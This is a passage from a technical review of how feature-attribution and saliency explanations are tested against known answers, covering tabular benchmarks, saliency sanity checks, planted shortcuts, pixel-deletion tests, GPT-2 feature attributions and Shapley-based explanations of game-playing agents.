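The top of the list changed more than that small drop suggests. At a correlation of 0.9, the overlap between the top five features in different runs averaged about 0.55 for single models. It rose to 0.86 with DASH, which in this paper averages models with varied settings, and to 0.92 when the averaged models differed only in their random seed. The true top five all belong to one group, so single models must often have ranked a feature from a weaker group in the top five.

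The researchers' formula uses the average of each group of features, so every feature in a group has the same effect on the outcome, and giving them equal credit correctly describes the process. The researchers describe equal credit as a target they chose, because a model may legitimately use one feature and not its near-duplicates. That is a fair defence of unequal credit when the explanation is meant to describe the model.

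They also tested whether a bigger model would help. A single model with about 15,000 trees, as many as DASH uses in total, gave less stable rankings than either DASH or single well-tuned models at every level of correlation. They attribute this to each new tree building on the arbitrary choices of earlier ones. That is probably only part of the reason, since the large model also predicted less accurately and had less stable rankings even when the features were uncorrelated.

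### Using agreement between models as a warning

The strength score requires the true formula, which nobody has for real data, so Wang and colleagues looked for a substitute that an analyst could calculate without it. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, ranked the features in each, and averaged the rank correlation over all 45 pairs of models. They also measured how often pairs of models made the same prediction. The table shows how closely each kind of agreement tracked the direction and strength scores across the datasets.

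| Agreement between models | SHAP direction | SHAP strength | LIME direction | LIME strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| In their predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When the models agreed on how to rank the features, the ranking was usually close to the true one. One possible explanation is that each model's ranking is the true ranking plus its own independent errors. The correlation between two models' rankings would then be roughly the square of each one's correlation with the truth. Two rankings that each correlate 0.9 with the truth would correlate about 0.81 with each other, compared with about 0.25 for two that each correlate 0.5 with the truth.

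Agreement in predictions is almost no evidence about the ranking, because models can reach the same predictions through different features. Agreement in explanations is also weak evidence about the direction of a feature's effect, because it compares only the size of the scores. Two models can both rank a feature third even if it raises the predicted outcome in one and lowers it in the other.

The calculation above fails if the models share an error. In the renewal simulation by Dillon and colleagues, accurate models would probably all learn that discounts are associated with customers leaving, and their agreement would make a wrong conclusion look reliable. This could not happen in the 81 datasets because the models had every feature in the formula. Hidden confounders can therefore make a ranking wrong even when the models agree, though low agreement is still a good reason to distrust a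 ranking.

The check is also slow. Wang and colleagues needed about 90 seconds for each SHAP explanation of their most accurate models, so they explained only 100 test cases per model.

It is less clear whether averaging the ten explanations improves them. According to the main text, averaging improved SHAP's direction score, but according to the appendix, it significantly lowered the score. According to both, the bad cases remained. Using four times as many background cases for SHAP made no significant difference.

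Caraker and colleagues propose checking each feature separately with a Feature Stability Index, which divides the variation in a feature's SHAP values between models by its average importance. In their simulations, features with no effect had an index three to four times as high as those with an effect, and ranking features by the index recovered the true order almost perfectly. However, ranking by importance alone also matched the true order closely. Because the index divides by importance, this result is weak evidence that the variation between models adds anything.

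The index can also miss that the order of two important features is due to chance, because it checks each feature separately. In the breast cancer data, the index helps classify both "worst perimeter" and "worst area" as robust, although retraining often reverses their order.

### Benchmarks with different right answers

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing methods. Two benchmarks from 2026 use tables of data with known answers, but one scores explanations against the model and the other scores them against the process that generated the data.

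Miró-Nicolau and colleagues score explanations against the model's own outputs. They trained a neural network on data with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The right score for a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. To compare an explanation with the right scores, they convert both sets of scores into shares of their totals. They then take the smaller of the two shares for each feature and add these up, so a perfect match gives 1. For the lender in the earlier section, gradient scores of (6, 5) become shares of 54.5% and 45.5%, and Shapley values of (4, 3) become 57.1% and 42.9%. The similarity between them is 54.5% plus 42.9%, or about 0.97.

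Plain gradients scored 0.98 on this benchmark, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients, 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME. Gradients were almost certain to score highest, because the benchmark tests the effect of one small step, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are designed to measure other quantities, so their lower scores show that they are poor substitutes for a gradient but don't show that they measured those quantities wrongly.

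*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) scores explanation methods against the known process that generated the data. The benchmark has three tasks with 20 features each, of which five or six affect the outcome and the rest are noise. Katakam also introduces AGOP-IxG, a method that resembles input × gradient but gives more weight to patterns of change that strongly affect the model's output across the training data. The table shows the share of the total score that each method gave to the noise features.

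| Method | Linear task | Task with curves and few features | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Input × gradient | 30% | 46% | 54% |

LIME fits a linear model, so it did well when the formula was linear and badly when it was not. On the linear task, 92% of its top five features were correct, the highest share of any method.

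It is harder to tell whether AGOP-IxG is really better than SHAP. The neural networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the random noise Katakam had added to the labels, but were right only about 85% of the time on new cases from the two harder tasks. Networks that memorise such labels probably use some of the noise features, and a faithful explanation would assign those features some importance. A method that removes this importance will score better when compared with the known process but may describe the model less accurately.

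The benchmark's rank correlations also understate how well the methods ranked the features. On the linear task, 15 features have a true score of exactly zero and tie for last place, but a trained network will give each of them a slightly different score. Even a method that ranked the five real features perfectly would therefore reach only about 0.76, and SHAP reached 0.64. On the task with curves, only two or three features enter the formula for each class, so the highest possible correlation is between 0.52 and 0.62. SHAP's correlation of 0.51 was close to that limit.

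The correct answers on the two harder tasks also depend on a particular definition of importance, the slope of the true formula times the feature's distance from its average. In one class of the interaction task, the formula is ab + c. If a and b are both 1, c is 0.8 and all three features are independent with an average of zero, the benchmark's correct scores are 1 for a, 1 for b and 0.8 for c. The exact Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so a method that calculated them perfectly would rank c first and be marked wrong.

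Some tests check only whether a program calculates its intended score correctly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses eight features with a known joint distribution, so estimates can be compared with the exact conditional Shapley values. A program can pass this test and still give a high score to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. The paper notes that methods that assume bell-curve data had an advantage because the simulated data followed a bell curve.

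A benchmark can generate its data from a known process without scoring explanations against that process. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for language models, builds its data from known causal structures but defines a faithful explanation as one that matches the model.

Earlier researchers took formulas from science instead of inventing them. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia and de França, 2024) tested explanation methods on 100 physics equations. SHAP and partial effects, a method based on slopes, were the most robust. Integrated Gradients was unstable with tree-based models, which have no useful gradients. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviewed tests that compare explanations with synthetic correct answers and found no consensus on how best to evaluate explanations.

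### Why a known formula does not settle the matter

Knowing the formula does not by itself give a true ranking of the features. *CAS* (2026) describes a benchmark with three possible interventions, such as three treatments that a patient might receive in any combination. The benchmark calculates exact Shapley values from the true outcome formula and compares them with those from a fitted random forest. For a case whose other features are all zero, and with the interactions at their middle setting, the formula gives:

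| | First intervention | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect when used alone | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value | 1.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Effect when added to the other two | 1.90 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

All nine numbers are correct. Someone who can make only one intervention should choose the third over the second, even though the third has the lower Shapley value. But if they are already using all three, they should drop the third despite its positive Shapley value.

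Wang and colleagues' strength score has the same limitation, because its true ranking comes from applying SHAP or LIME to the formula. A high strength score shows that the trained model was a good substitute for the formula, but not that the ranking would help anyone choose what to change. The direction score is better evidence on that point, because it compares the explanation with how the formula's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed.

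The simulated world is also much simpler than most real ones. In the 81 datasets, only the recorded features and a little random noise affect the outcome. No feature is an effect of the outcome, as glucose was in the breakfast example, and no feature affects the outcome by changing another feature. Real records often break all of these conditions. The failures in the 81 datasets are a stronger guide to real data than the high averages, because the failures occurred even under conditions that favoured the methods.

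## Trained networks with known features inserted or removed

Nobody can write down the formula inside a large neural network, but researchers can change the network in a known way and check whether its explanations change accordingly. They can scramble its weights, plant a shortcut in its training data, delete parts of its inputs or alter its internal activity. These tests address only the model question. Most use images, where an explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the attribution for each pixel or region.

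### Scrambling the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If a saliency map looks the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, it can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and comparing the new maps with the originals. In a related test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it learns nothing that helps with new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

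Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. This gradient method discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

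The outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients and input × gradient maps after several blocks of layers were given random weights. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were included. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so the image stays visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

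Later work found weaknesses in the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that maps of pure random noise get almost the best possible score, because two unrelated noise patterns never look alike. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass. A second weakness is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

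The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes networks trained on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test. Like the original paper, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the methods that leave gradients unmodified all responded to randomisation.

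Passing is therefore weak evidence for a method, and failing is a reason to test it in another way. One such test compares two maps of the same image, one for the correct class and one for a random wrong class. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) found that the two maps from Guided Backpropagation had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. For Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, the similarity was 0.61. This suggests that on ordinary photographs, Guided Backpropagation reveals little about why a network chose one class over another.

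### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also create a known answer by training a network to rely on an irrelevant feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained a network to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands. They pasted a hospital tag onto every X-ray from the pre-puberty group, so the network could recognise that group by the tag alone. They trained other networks on images with added stripes or a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

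To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the shortcut's class. For the normal networks, the figure had to be below 10%.

They then made explanation maps for images that contained the tag and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The table shows the average similarity, where 1 means identical.

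| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the tag can therefore run an explanation method on some tagged images and see the tag highlighted. But the methods also tend to highlight the tag when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the network that ignored the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

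But the similarity measure is crude. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied it to simple images of hearts and ovals and found that maps of pure noise scored 0.965, against 1.000 for perfect maps. The measure could therefore miss a real difference between networks that rely on the tag and networks that ignore it, so the evidence for false alarms is less certain than it appears from the table.

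### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Finding a shortcut is much harder for an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. If the images she inspects have no tag, no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps of untagged images from normal networks and networks that relied on the tag. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' scale. But an engineer with only one network has no other maps to compare with hers. Even with a second network, she couldn't assume that a shortcut caused the difference, because retraining alone can change explanations.

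The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a network that relied on a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, the midpoint of the scale, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only for participants who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

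Cardozo and colleagues asked whether saliency maps contain information that people miss. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 200 networks on simple images of shapes, 100 that relied on the shortcut and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their maps, and tested it on maps from 60 networks left out of its training.

| Planted shortcut | Correct, all images | Correct, images of the affected class without the shortcut |
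|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 84% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 86% |

The classifier did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so relying on a shortcut leaves traces in the maps even when the shortcut is absent from the image. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of networks with the same shortcut, so a hospital could use this method only for shortcuts it already suspects and can reproduce. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could use the maps to discover an unknown shortcut.

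### Deleting the highest-scoring pixels

Deletion tests can check a map of the pixels a network relies on without a planted shortcut. If the map is correct, deleting those pixels should hurt the network's predictions more than deleting others. But something has to replace the deleted pixels, usually a flat average colour, and the network wasn't trained on photographs full of grey specks. Its accuracy may fall because the images look strange, even if they still contain enough information to identify the object.

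Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem is. Their network correctly classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. When they deleted a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the useful information.

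Their solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Calculate a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. A lower accuracy counts as a better result for the attribution method.

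They deleted pixels from the images in ImageNet and in collections of bird and food photographs, and trained five networks on each modified dataset. Deleting the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad did no better. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of those scores, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar weakness on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

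Retraining solves one problem, but the new network is not the one that the map explained. As with LOCO, the new network can use overlapping information, in this case from neighbouring pixels that the original did not use. A map can therefore be right about the original network and still score poorly on ROAR.

### What the gaps give away

The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, and deleting the object leaves a grey patch on the same side. A retrained network can use the patch's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

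Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a network using only the pattern of deleted pixels from each CIFAR-10 image. It identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes the gaps left by deleted pixels harder to see. It fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all their values together.

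This change made the results much more consistent. With a fixed colour, deleting the most important pixels first gave a ranking of eight attribution methods that was unrelated to the ranking from deleting the least important first (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. When the most important pixels were deleted first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

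When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four variants with the fixed colour but first with the new filling. SmoothGrad's poor result in the original ROAR study may therefore be due more to the grey patches than to the method.

ROAD did not remove every bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before using them to choose which pixels to delete. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't add any to the map. In symbols,

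I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where A is the map, k(A) is the blurred map, X is the image, and Z stands for the network and the attribution method. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Even so, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

A better score after blurring can be legitimate, because averaging neighbouring scores can remove noise and bring out information already in the map. A comparison of two random patterns is stronger evidence of bias. On photographs of 200 bird species, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were deleted at random, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neither pattern depends on a network, so ROAR gives better scores to compact gaps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two most successful methods tended to remove whole objects, which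 may explain part of those methods' advantage.

### Image benchmarks in late 2026

Kavak and Wachinger's comparison shows how much results still depend on the choice of measure. They tested 15 attribution methods on photographs of everyday objects, pets and flowers, using two networks and nine measures. The table gives results for some of the methods on three of the measures. The deletion score is the average probability of the correct class as pixels are removed, starting with those ranked most important, so lower is better. The insertion score is the same average as the pixels are restored, so higher is better. For the correlation, they deleted random sets of pixels and compared each set's total attribution with the resulting fall in the network's output.

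| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation (one network only) | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients, curved path from an image generator | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, one random-noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, average over 16 random-noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.21 |

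Several recent methods use image generators to find a curved path from the baseline to the image. Kavak and Wachinger found that most of the benefit comes from replacing the black baseline. A straight path from random noise did about as well as the curved paths or better, without a generator.

One measure is not enough to judge an explanation method. Guided Backpropagation's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 84% of images, compared with 71% for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and its deletion score was also better. But its maps barely depend on the class they are supposed to explain, and its scores are uncorrelated with the effect of deleting random sets of pixels.

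The method in the last row is Kavak and Wachinger's own, and it ranked first on seven of the nine measures. Its correlation is still only 0.21, so its scores are a poor guide to how much a given set of pixels matters. The deletion tests replace deleted pixels with the average colour and do not retrain the network. The researchers describe using the average colour as a way to avoid unnatural images, but Hooker and colleagues also used it in the test where their network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. It is therefore unclear how much of a good deletion score comes from finding the right pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

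### Changing features inside a language model

Researchers can also change a network's internal activity instead of its inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features. People can often attach a meaning to each feature. Because most features are inactive at any moment, switching one off may disrupt the network less than deleting pixels from its input.

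Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested attributions for internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of input × gradient to score 116 features. To measure each feature's effect, they increased its activity inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

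For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The scores did not predict the direction of the effects, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore not evidence that they have found the features that affect the language model.

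The design helps explain this gap, because the scores explain the probe, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's own output. Even with a linear probe, for which SHAP values are exact, the correlation between the scores and the size of the effects was only 0.26. Errors in computing the SHAP values can't explain that result, so the probe and GPT-2 must use the features differently.

Second, the researchers averaged each feature's positive and negative scores over many reviews. For a linear probe, that average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in the explained reviews and in the background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is arbitrary. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41. SHAP scores for individual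 sentences also avoid the averaging, but among active features their correlations with the size and direction of the effects were only 0.08 to 0.20.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences, and added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to others that had no sentiment word. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance level, to measure whether features whose activity had changed scored higher than features chosen at random.

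| Edit | GPT-2's preference moved the right way | AUC, SHAP for the sentence | AUC, average SHAP | AUC, probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment added | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Sentiment deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

The attributions were fairly good at identifying the features that responded to an added sentiment, but hardly better than guessing after a deletion, even though the deletion usually changed GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The position of the edits may also matter, because the added clause always came at the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Adding and deleting the same word in the same place would distinguish between the two explanations.

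## Game-playing agents tested by changing the game

In a video game, researchers can test an explanation by changing the environment, running the same agent again, and seeing whether its behaviour and results change. This directly tests which features of the environment drive the agent's decisions and outcomes, and is rarely possible with patients or customers.

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. In the Atari game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The state is the situation at one moment, including the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks. An action is a move such as left or right, and the reward is the points that follow. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average value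 of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Many agents also learn to estimate the expected return from each state. Researchers call this estimate a value function, but "value estimate" is clearer because Shapley's formula has an unrelated value function for coalitions.

### Saliency maps for agents

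A saliency map for an agent shows which parts of the screen affect its choice of action or its value estimate. Three common kinds adapt methods from image classification:

- Gradient saliency, also called Jacobian saliency, uses plain gradients for each pixel.
- Perturbation saliency is a form of occlusion that blurs one small patch of the screen at a time.
- Object saliency finds whole objects, such as the ball, by matching the screen against stored pictures. It then paints over each object and measures the change in the value estimates.

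Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that perturbation methods change one place at a time and so ignore the joint effect of several features. An agent shown only the highlighted parts of the screen might therefore choose a different action. Their method trains a second network to find pixels that are enough to produce the agent's action and whose removal leaves the agent close to undecided. It still replaces the hidden pixels with background, so the agent may see screens that would never appear in the game.

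### What researchers concluded from the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps. They started with 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on the maps, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims had any support from further experiments.

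Some of the claims are impossible to test. For example, one paper concluded that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. Other claims would have been easy to test, such as another paper's conclusion that a racing agent prepared for the next race because it recognised the colours of dawn. Nobody tested this by changing the colour of the sky.

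Two of the three tested claims came from Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to the route. The agent ignored it and repeated its moves from training. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared a triangular formation of ships. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same strategy and failed. In the third case, visualisations suggested that a submarine agent had not learned to surface for air, and test games confirmed that it died mainly of suffocation.

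### Changing the game instead of the picture

A game program stores the positions of its objects and draws the screen from them. The agent's network receives only the screen. Blurring a patch changes the screen but not the stored positions, so the network receives an unfamiliar image, as in the pixel-deletion tests. If a researcher changes the ball's stored position instead, the game draws an ordinary screen with the ball in a new place.

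Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the stored state. They trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar, watched the agents' saliency maps, and wrote down claims that the maps seemed to support. They then edited the game to test each claim. An edit should change only what the claim is about, but some edits change more than that. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy, so it would be hard to tell which change mattered.

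One well-known claim is that Breakout agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The saliency map did highlight the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it by mirroring the bricks or shifting them sideways. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and mirroring the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. The researchers did not report whether the agent still aimed at the moved tunnel, so their result undermines the map as evidence of aiming but doesn't show that the agent never aims.

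The second test used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Amidar runs the same way every time, so an agent could use the score to tell how far through the game it is and repeat a memorised move. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps. At each step, they compared the change in the agent's reward with the change in the score's saliency, both relative to normal play.

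| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between change in reward and change in object saliency |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.12 |

The agent did worse under all four changes, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. Changes in saliency account for at most about 7% of the variation in the changes in reward, since the strongest correlation between them was 0.27.

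The paper describes all but one of these four correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix shows that three are significant. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because successive steps of a game are not independent and the significance test therefore overstates the evidence. The researchers also set saliency to zero and froze the reward after the agent died, which could by itself produce some positive correlation.

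The map correctly showed that the agent relied on the score, since changing the score hurt the agent's play. But the map did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would hurt its play the most.

The third test concerned the enemies in Amidar. Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to attend to them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames and reported no correlation, but their figures are mixed. With perturbation saliency, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer to the player, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32.

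When the researchers moved the enemies, most of this pattern disappeared. With perturbation saliency, only one enemy still had a statistically significant correlation, of −0.13. With object saliency, all five correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. The pattern in ordinary play may therefore come from something that varies with distance, such as where the enemies are on the board. As in the discount example, intervening gave a different result from observing. The test measured only saliency, so the agent may still have been good at avoiding nearby enemies.

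Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. Their experiments, which covered two games and one learning algorithm, show that inferring an agent's behaviour from a saliency map can fail, but not how often.

### Separate scores for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Many explanations of agents also leave unclear what the scores measure. A feature might affect the agent's next action, the return it gets, or only the return that someone would predict. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework called SVERL to separate these. In its 2025 version, Beechey and colleagues calculate three sets of Shapley values for each state. The formula is the usual one, but hiding a feature means something different in each set:

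- Behaviour: How likely would the agent be to take this action if it knew only some of the features? SVERL takes all the states the agent visits that match the known features, and averages the probability of the action over them. States that the agent visits more often count for more.
- Outcome: What return would the agent get if it acted on that partial knowledge? It uses the averaged probabilities whenever it is in the state being explained and its normal policy everywhere else.
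- Prediction: What return would an observer predict from the known features? SVERL averages the value estimate over the matching states, and the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

In symbols, if C is the set of known features, s is the state being explained and s′ is any state that matches it on C, the value functions of a coalition are

behaviour: Σ p(s′ | C) × π(s′, a)

outcome: expected return from s, using the behaviour formula at s and π elsewhere

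prediction: Σ p(s′ | C) × V(s′)

Here p(s′ | C) is how often the agent is in s′ when it observes those features, π(s′, a) is the probability that it takes action a there, and V is the value estimate.

The self-driving vehicle from the opening section gets a different answer from each set. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and at the second it points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn costs one point and arriving earns ten, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The scores at the first junction are:

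| What the scores explain | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of turning right) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without either feature, the vehicle would turn right half the time. Either feature is enough to identify the junction, so they share the credit for the turn. Both turns lead to the same return, so neither feature affects the outcome. An observer who knew neither feature would predict a return of 8.5, the average of the two junctions, and learning either one would lower the prediction to 8.

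At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. Hiding both features from it would reduce its return from 9 to 4, so each feature has an outcome score of 2.5 there.

SVERL uses the conditional rule for hidden features, so distance gets half the credit for the turn even if the vehicle reads only the arrow. The marginal rule would give direction 0.5 and distance 0, but applying it requires knowing what the vehicle would do at signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional rule for that reason. But someone who wants to know which part of the sign to repaint to make this vehicle turn left would need the marginal scores.

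### Why explaining a value estimate does not explain performance

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value estimate. Beechey and colleagues use a small grid to show what this leaves out. It has two columns and two rows, with the goal just above the top row. The agent starts in the bottom row, and the best move is always north. Each move costs one point and reaching the goal earns ten, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. For an agent in the bottom-left square:

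| What is known | Predicted return | Actual return if the agent acts on this |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.5 | 8 |
| Column only | 8.5 | 8 |
| Row only | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Explaining the value estimate gives the row a score of −0.5, because knowing the row lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8. But the agent goes north whatever it knows, so knowing the row doesn't change its return, and the outcome score is 0. The prediction score is calculated with the agent's behaviour held fixed, so it doesn't measure what the agent would lose without the information.

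Explaining a value estimate can also hide features that matter. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is zero for every position it reaches, and explaining that estimate gives all nine squares a score of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row, the player must see those two squares to block the third. The outcome scores are highest for those two squares.

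A feature can have a negative outcome score even when hiding it would not help the agent. In one square of another grid, the agent gets a return of 7 when it knows both its row and column, 7 with only the column, 6.5 with only the row, and 6.83 with neither. The row's score is about −0.17 because knowing the row alone makes a wrong move more likely. But this agent also knows the column, so it would get 7 with or without the row.

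Outcome scores also describe a hypothetical agent that fills in missing information from its past experience. A real agent with a covered camera may behave differently, so these scores cannot replace a test that changes the environment.

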